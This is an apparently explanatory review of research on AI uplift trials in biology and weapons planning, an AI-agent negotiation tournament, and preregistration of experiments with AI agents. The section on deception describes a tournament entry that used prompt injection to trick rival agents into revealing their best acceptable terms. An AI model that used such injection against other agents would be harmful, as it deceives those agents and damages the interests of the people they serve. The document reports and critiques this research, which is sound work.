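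*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks over eight weeks, with or without AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99. The interval excludes a fivefold increase but includes a 2.5-fold one, so the trial is reassuring if the threshold for concern is 5 but inconclusive if it is 2.5. AI may also have helped in ways the completion rate doesn't measure, because people using it tended to get further through the individual steps.

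*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, used at Amazon. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans in four weapons domains, and specialists graded them without knowing which involved AI. To cross the threshold, the model had to raise scores by at least 10% of the grading scale, a measure that avoids the problem of small denominators. The gain also had to remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for testing many outcomes. The model crossed the threshold in one domain, but Amazon reports that it no longer did so after further training and changes to its content filters.

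Vaccaro and her co-authors warn against relying on Bonferroni corrections because they can hide real risks. Amazon's rule also required a gain both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones, which makes it even more likely to miss a real risk. Amazon's one positive finding is therefore stronger evidence than its three negative ones.

Other researchers disagree about what such trials are for. Romero-Severson and colleagues piloted a laboratory study and concluded in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". They prefer to describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, and they argue that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions can help explain why uplift occurs, but a company deciding whether to release a model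 still faces a yes-or-no choice.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 recommendations from May 2026, leans the opposite way from Vaccaro's paper on errors. It recommends requiring p-values below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could mislead a young field. In a safety test, that threshold would make dangers easier to miss unless the study were larger. Keeping 95% power would take about 50% more participants, which is expensive but possible.

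### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks

Researchers cannot ethically have volunteers carry out an attack, so the paper proposes proxy tasks, which are safe but require similar skills. A proxy is useful only if uplift on it predicts uplift on the dangerous task. The recommended threshold in the main text is an R² above 0.25 on similar tasks, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results. The threshold in the appendix is only a correlation of 0.25, which is equivalent to an R² of about 0.06, so a proxy could pass while leaving about 94% of the variation unexplained.

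The appendix also offers a formula for judging how similar two tasks are. Experts rate each task on 18 characteristics, such as complexity, the knowledge it requires and how easily others could detect it. With p and t as the ratings of the proxy and the target, and w as the weight of each characteristic, the formula amounts to:

similarity = Σwpt / (Σwp × Σwt)

Vaccaro and colleagues present this similarity measure as an example that still needs validation, but data would not fix the fact that doubling every weight halves the similarity when neither task has changed. Their worked example gives a similarity of 0.78 without listing the weights. Equal weights that add up to 1 would give 1.08 for the same ratings.

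The example then converts 0.78 into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid, using coefficients that the paper assumes for illustration. With those coefficients, a similarity of zero would still give a 68% chance.

Even with a better formula, a harder problem would remain. The validation procedure calls for measuring uplift on both the proxy and the target, but researchers use a proxy because they cannot safely test the target. They can check whether uplift on one harmless task predicts uplift on another, then assume that the relationship extends to dangerous tasks, but experiments on harmless tasks cannot confirm that assumption.

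### Keeping up with new models

Human trials are slow and expensive. A researcher on the 153-person trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and said four leading models came out while it was running. Vaccaro's paper suggests estimating uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier human trials. Developers would then run new trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

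The idea is sensible, but the paper's review contains only nine ratios, which come from different tasks and were scored differently. The laboratory trial also shows that benchmark results and uplift can differ widely. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions, yet access to leading models produced no significant gain in completing the laboratory sequence. METR reports that this surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions. The METR article proposes large trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do. These trials would also supply the data that a regression needs.

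### What the paper asks of institutions

The recommendations give each group a part in building this evidence:

- **Developers** should estimate uplift before release, run human trials on the most serious risks and publish the scores with confidence intervals.
- **Researchers** should explain which features of tasks and AI systems cause uplift, and share their forecasting tools.
- **Funders** should pay for work on methods and proxy tasks, follow users over several generations of models, and offer small, fast grants when a model shows an unexpected jump in ability.
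- **Regulators** should set thresholds that trigger closer oversight, while government AI safety institutes keep secure registries of study plans and results.

Aguirre and colleagues likewise call on regulators to make developers report uplift. Secrecy is an obstacle. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were not expected to be made public, for security or commercial reasons. A secure registry would let independent reviewers examine such studies without releasing dangerous details.

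Regulators would also have to settle what they mean by uplift. The May guidelines avoid the word as a main label because it implies that AI improves performance, when AI may have no effect or make performance worse. Paskov and colleagues call the term a "misnomer" for the same reason. Vaccaro's table includes an "uplift" of 0.94, which is a small drop in performance. The UK institute applies the term to misuse, while some researchers apply it to any gain in performance.

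Vaccaro and colleagues use the tools people already have as the baseline for measuring AI's effect, but those tools increasingly include AI. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had to keep Google's AI summaries out of their control group's searches. If regulators let the baseline change along with ordinary technology, each new model may appear to add little, even as the total help available to an attacker grows. Measuring that total requires a control group with no AI, while judging the effect of one new release requires a control group using the models already on the market.

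## Experiments with AI agents: negotiation and preregistration

In the work described so far, the AI system helped or advised a person. More recently, Vaccaro has studied AI agents that negotiate with one another, with no person involved once the exchange begins. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan. Research on human negotiation suggests that friendliness and toughness both affect the outcome, but it was unclear whether either would affect negotiations between AI agents.

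### The tournament

In February 2025, Vaccaro, Michael Caosun, Harang Ju, Sinan Aral and Jared Curhan held an online AI negotiation competition. Entrants each wrote a prompt, or instructions in ordinary language, and a language model negotiated by following it. The competition drew 278 people from more than 40 countries. They based it on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which experts submitted strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other.

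Vaccaro and colleagues count 180,098 negotiations in the July 2025 revision of *Advancing AI Negotiations*, which later appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every pair of agents negotiated each scenario twice, once in each role. The preliminary round therefore had 254 × 253 = 64,262 negotiations, and the final round had 3 × 197 × 196 = 115,836. The supplement's figure of "about 120,000" matches the total for the final round alone.

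The table and chair negotiations were only about price. A shop would buy the chair for $40 and sold similar ones for $120, so any price in between suited both sides. Each agent's score was the amount by which it beat the shop's price, so a sale at $90 gave the seller $50 and the buyer $30. If there was no deal, both scored zero. The contracts covered several issues, so agents could give way on one they cared little about in return for one they cared about more. Each agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and got 500 if the talks failed. The organisers also measured the two sides' combined points, the number of messages, and each agent's rating of the impression its opponent left.

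### Scoring warmth and dominance

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and understanding the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. "The Art of the Deal", an agent told to win by ruthless tactics, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance, while "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 and 20. An agent could also score high on both. "Therapist 2.0", told to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get a better deal, scored 95 and 85. One researcher rated a random fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings correlated well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance).

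The link between warmth and good ratings from counterparts is partly circular, because the rating instructions listed advice on improving the counterpart's impression as an example of warmth, and that impression was also one of the outcomes. This problem does not affect the link between warmth and reaching deals.

### Why warm agents did better

The researchers then estimated how an agent's results varied with its two scores:

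result = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

The table converts their estimates into the change in an agent's average score that goes with 50 more points of warmth or dominance. "All" includes failed talks, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Bargain (average score) | Warmth, all | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table ($37) | +$6 | −$6 | −$1 (n.s.) | +$0.50 (n.s.) |
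| Chair ($28) | +$3 | −$1 (n.s.) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment (1,634 points) | +112 | −33 | +26 (n.s.) | +28 |
| Rental (1,900 points) | +226 | −90 | −17 (n.s.) | +10 (n.s.) |

Warm agents did better overall in all four negotiations, but in three of them they got significantly less when they reached a deal. The rental contract shows how both can be true. A signed contract was worth about 2,740 points to each side on average, compared with 500 for no deal. The combined scores imply that agents with 50 more points of warmth reached deals about 12 percentage points more often. Those extra deals, each worth 2,240 points more than no deal, raise the average by about 270 points, while getting 90 points less in the two-thirds of talks that succeed lowers it by only about 60.

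Vaccaro and colleagues report that warmer agents did better on every main measure, including combined value and the counterpart's rating. These results largely reflect whether the agents reached a deal. When two agents agreed on an employment contract, their combined score hardly varied (about 4,290, with a standard deviation of 87), so agents created value mainly by reaching agreement. Ratings also depended mainly on agreement. Counterparts gave an average rating of about 5.6 after a deal, and the overall averages imply about 2.3 after failed contract talks. Among completed deals, 50 more points of warmth changed the rating by at most 0.02.

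In all four bargains, an agent gained more from its counterpart's warmth than from its own. In the rental talks, an agent gained 325 points when its counterpart was 50 points warmer, compared with about 230 when the agent itself was. Entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the preliminary round. After receiving feedback on it, the 157 people who competed in both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

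Warmth and dominance together explain 1% or less of the variance in scores between individual negotiations. Each result also depends on the counterpart, the role and chance, but much of that averages out over hundreds of negotiations. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the two qualities account for about a tenth of the variance in agents' average scores for the chair and about a quarter for the contracts.

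### Deception and preparation

"Inject+Voss" came second in value claimed. It used prompt injection, which means writing text that a language model mistakes for an instruction, to trick counterparts into disclosing the best terms they would accept. It then held out for those terms. It ranked in the bottom 12% of agents for the impression it left, which lowered its overall rank because the competition also rewarded good impressions.

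Vaccaro and colleagues interpret Inject+Voss's low rating as a sign that exploitation damages relationships between agents as it does between people. But the counterparts may not have recognised the deception. The prompt also told the agent to keep resisting offers, which could easily prevent a deal, and failed negotiations received poor ratings whatever the cause. The paper does not report how often Inject+Voss reached agreement, so the low rating is weak evidence that deception damages relationships between agents.

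The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its prompt included instructions to analyse its role, rank its goals, set a range of acceptable prices and a walk-away point, consider what the other side wanted and choose a strategy. It also had to keep this analysis hidden from its counterpart. NegoMate earned the most points in the contract talks and came second for the impression it left and third for combined value.

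Negotiation teachers have long recommended this kind of preparation, but few people could repeat it before hundreds of talks. The success of one prompt doesn't show which parts of it mattered. To test whether the written preparation did, researchers would have to remove it from NegoMate and add it to other agents. The benefit may also be smaller with newer models, many of which reason before answering without being told to.

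### How far the findings carry

Entrants chose how warm to make their agents rather than being assigned warmth at random, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones. An agent called "Loser", whose entire prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", scored 0 for both warmth and dominance, so its failures count toward the poor record of cold agents even though the prompt did not ask for coldness. The main analysis did not adjust for prompt length or the writer's experience. A stronger test would add warm or cold wording at random to otherwise identical prompts.

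All the agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers chose it partly because it was cheap and followed instructions closely. They told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that its behaviour would come from the entrant's prompt. The model could bargain badly: in one published exchange, Therapist 2.0 charmed a buyer into paying $126 for a chair and a small cushion, when the shop sold similar chairs for $120.

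Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models negotiate better. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than when both sides' agents were equally capable. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models and found that better models did not negotiate better. A more capable model might be less affected by warmth or tricks, so the effect of warmth needs testing on several models.

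The setting favoured agents that reached agreement, because agents lost out when talks failed and no agent remembered earlier dealings with the same counterpart. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

### The case for preregistration

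At the prices and text lengths in the supplement, repeating all 38,612 of the tournament's chair negotiations would cost about $35. But this low cost also allows a researcher to keep changing an experiment until it gives the result they want. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers should therefore preregister experiments with agents, so that their plans are public before the data come in. She is the sole author of the paper, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

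In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated a large set of published psychology experiments. The original experiments had reported statistically significant results 97% of the time, but only 36% of the repeats did. One cause was that researchers could look at their results before making many defensible choices, such as which participants to exclude or when to stop collecting data.

With no real effect, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20, so someone who tries 20 independent versions of an experiment has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. With human participants, that would mean recruiting and paying people for 20 experiments. Experiments with AI agents cost little to rerun, as benchmarks do, but they give researchers more to adjust.

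Vaccaro lists choices that researchers can make at every stage of an experiment. They can switch models, reword the prompt, change the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) or let the agent reason more. If a model refuses to answer, they can ask again, drop the case or count the refusal as a response. A reader who sees only the final version of the experiment cannot tell how many other versions the researchers tried first.

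### One test in 2,430 versions

To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro ran an experiment on anchoring, the pull of a number seen beforehand that she had studied in people in her COMPAS work. She varied six features:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts: one gave the model a human-like persona, one offered an incentive, and one condition had none
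- three anchor distances: high, medium and low
- three ways of presenting the anchor: as a comparison, embedded in the text or as an incidental detail
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers: keep them or exclude them

The combinations give 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions, and she calculated an anchoring index for each. Human studies typically find indices of 0.3 to 0.6. Hers ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, where they moved further than the anchor did. A researcher could choose versions in which models anchor as people do, or versions in which they don't anchor at all. Reporting human-like anchoring in "three models from different families" could make such a selective result look robust.

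Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor. The wide range may partly reflect real differences between models, or between questions, in the strength of anchoring, and those differences would be a finding in themselves. Some of the range may also be noise. Vaccaro does not report how many answers went into each index, and the most extreme of 2,430 noisy estimates would lie far apart even if the true effect never changed. A researcher looking for a particular result could exploit either real differences or noise, so her warning is valid. But the range does not show how much the choices themselves alter the effect.

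### The template

Researchers using Vaccaro's proposed registration form give the exact version of the model, all its settings and the full wording of every prompt. They also state their main outcome, their statistical test and their plan for handling refusals and malformed answers. If another model will grade the responses, they specify that model and its instructions too.

The form also requires researchers to disclose work done before registration, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Those who plan to check a finding across several models or prompts must list them all in advance and report every result. Researchers can change the plan in response to early data if they have already written down the rule for doing so, such as using harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. They can also do exploratory work as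 long as they label it as such.

Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require registration, and at least to ask authors who did not register to explain why. She also suggests that funders consider making registration a condition of grants.

### Objections

The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense when experiments are expensive. When one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to register, because expense no longer limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try. She notes that reanalysing published data for a meta-analysis also costs almost nothing, and that registration has wide support there because researchers have so many choices.

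The low cost of these experiments also helps sceptics, because anyone with the code can rerun one and try other prompts. Vaccaro answers that shared code reproduces only the version its authors chose to publish, and that busy reviewers are unlikely to test alternatives. She is right that readers can't see abandoned attempts in the code, but an outsider who tries new prompts learns whether the finding holds more widely, which registration alone cannot show. Because the experiments cost little, it is reasonable to expect both registration and reruns with new prompts.

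A harder objection to preregistration is that researchers can explore first, find a version of the experiment that works and then register that version. Vaccaro's answer is that the registration must include a history of pilot tests. She concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about this history, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if they must also share raw outputs.

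The problem is worse with agents than with people, even when everyone is honest. A psychologist who registers a study after a promising pilot then recruits new participants, so a fluke in the pilot will probably disappear. A language model given the same prompt at a low temperature tends to repeat its earlier answers. If an odd phrase in the prompt produced the effect, the registered experiment will reproduce the effect and appear to confirm the finding. Confirming the finding requires new material, such as prompts, questions or models that the researcher did not use while exploring. Vaccaro's form allows for this but does not require it.

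### The negotiation study by the same standard

Vaccaro had preregistered her 2024 meta-analysis, but the July 2025 revision of the negotiation paper does not mention a preregistration. The competition took place before she published the template, and its design already removed some of the researcher choices that worry her. Entrants wrote the prompts, and every agent negotiated with every other, so the researchers could not select convenient prompts or pairings. The supplement includes the instructions for rating warmth, the temperature setting and a disclosure that an alternative analysis failed to run properly. The researchers also promised to release the transcripts, prompts and code.

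The study also falls short of the template in other ways. The researchers name GPT-4o-mini but don't give a dated version. They report that pilot tests guided the temperature and the opening instruction, but not how many alternatives they tried. They also had to decide how to define warmth, which outcomes to compare and which transcript features to analyse, and readers cannot tell which of these decisions came before the results.

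This matters little for the main finding, because warm agents reached more deals in all four bargains, each time with p < 0.001. Two other results are more fragile. Warm agents had higher overall gains in the price bargains (p = 0.012), and dominant agents earned more points in completed contracts (p = 0.026). The dominant agents' advantage was significant for employment contracts but not for rentals.
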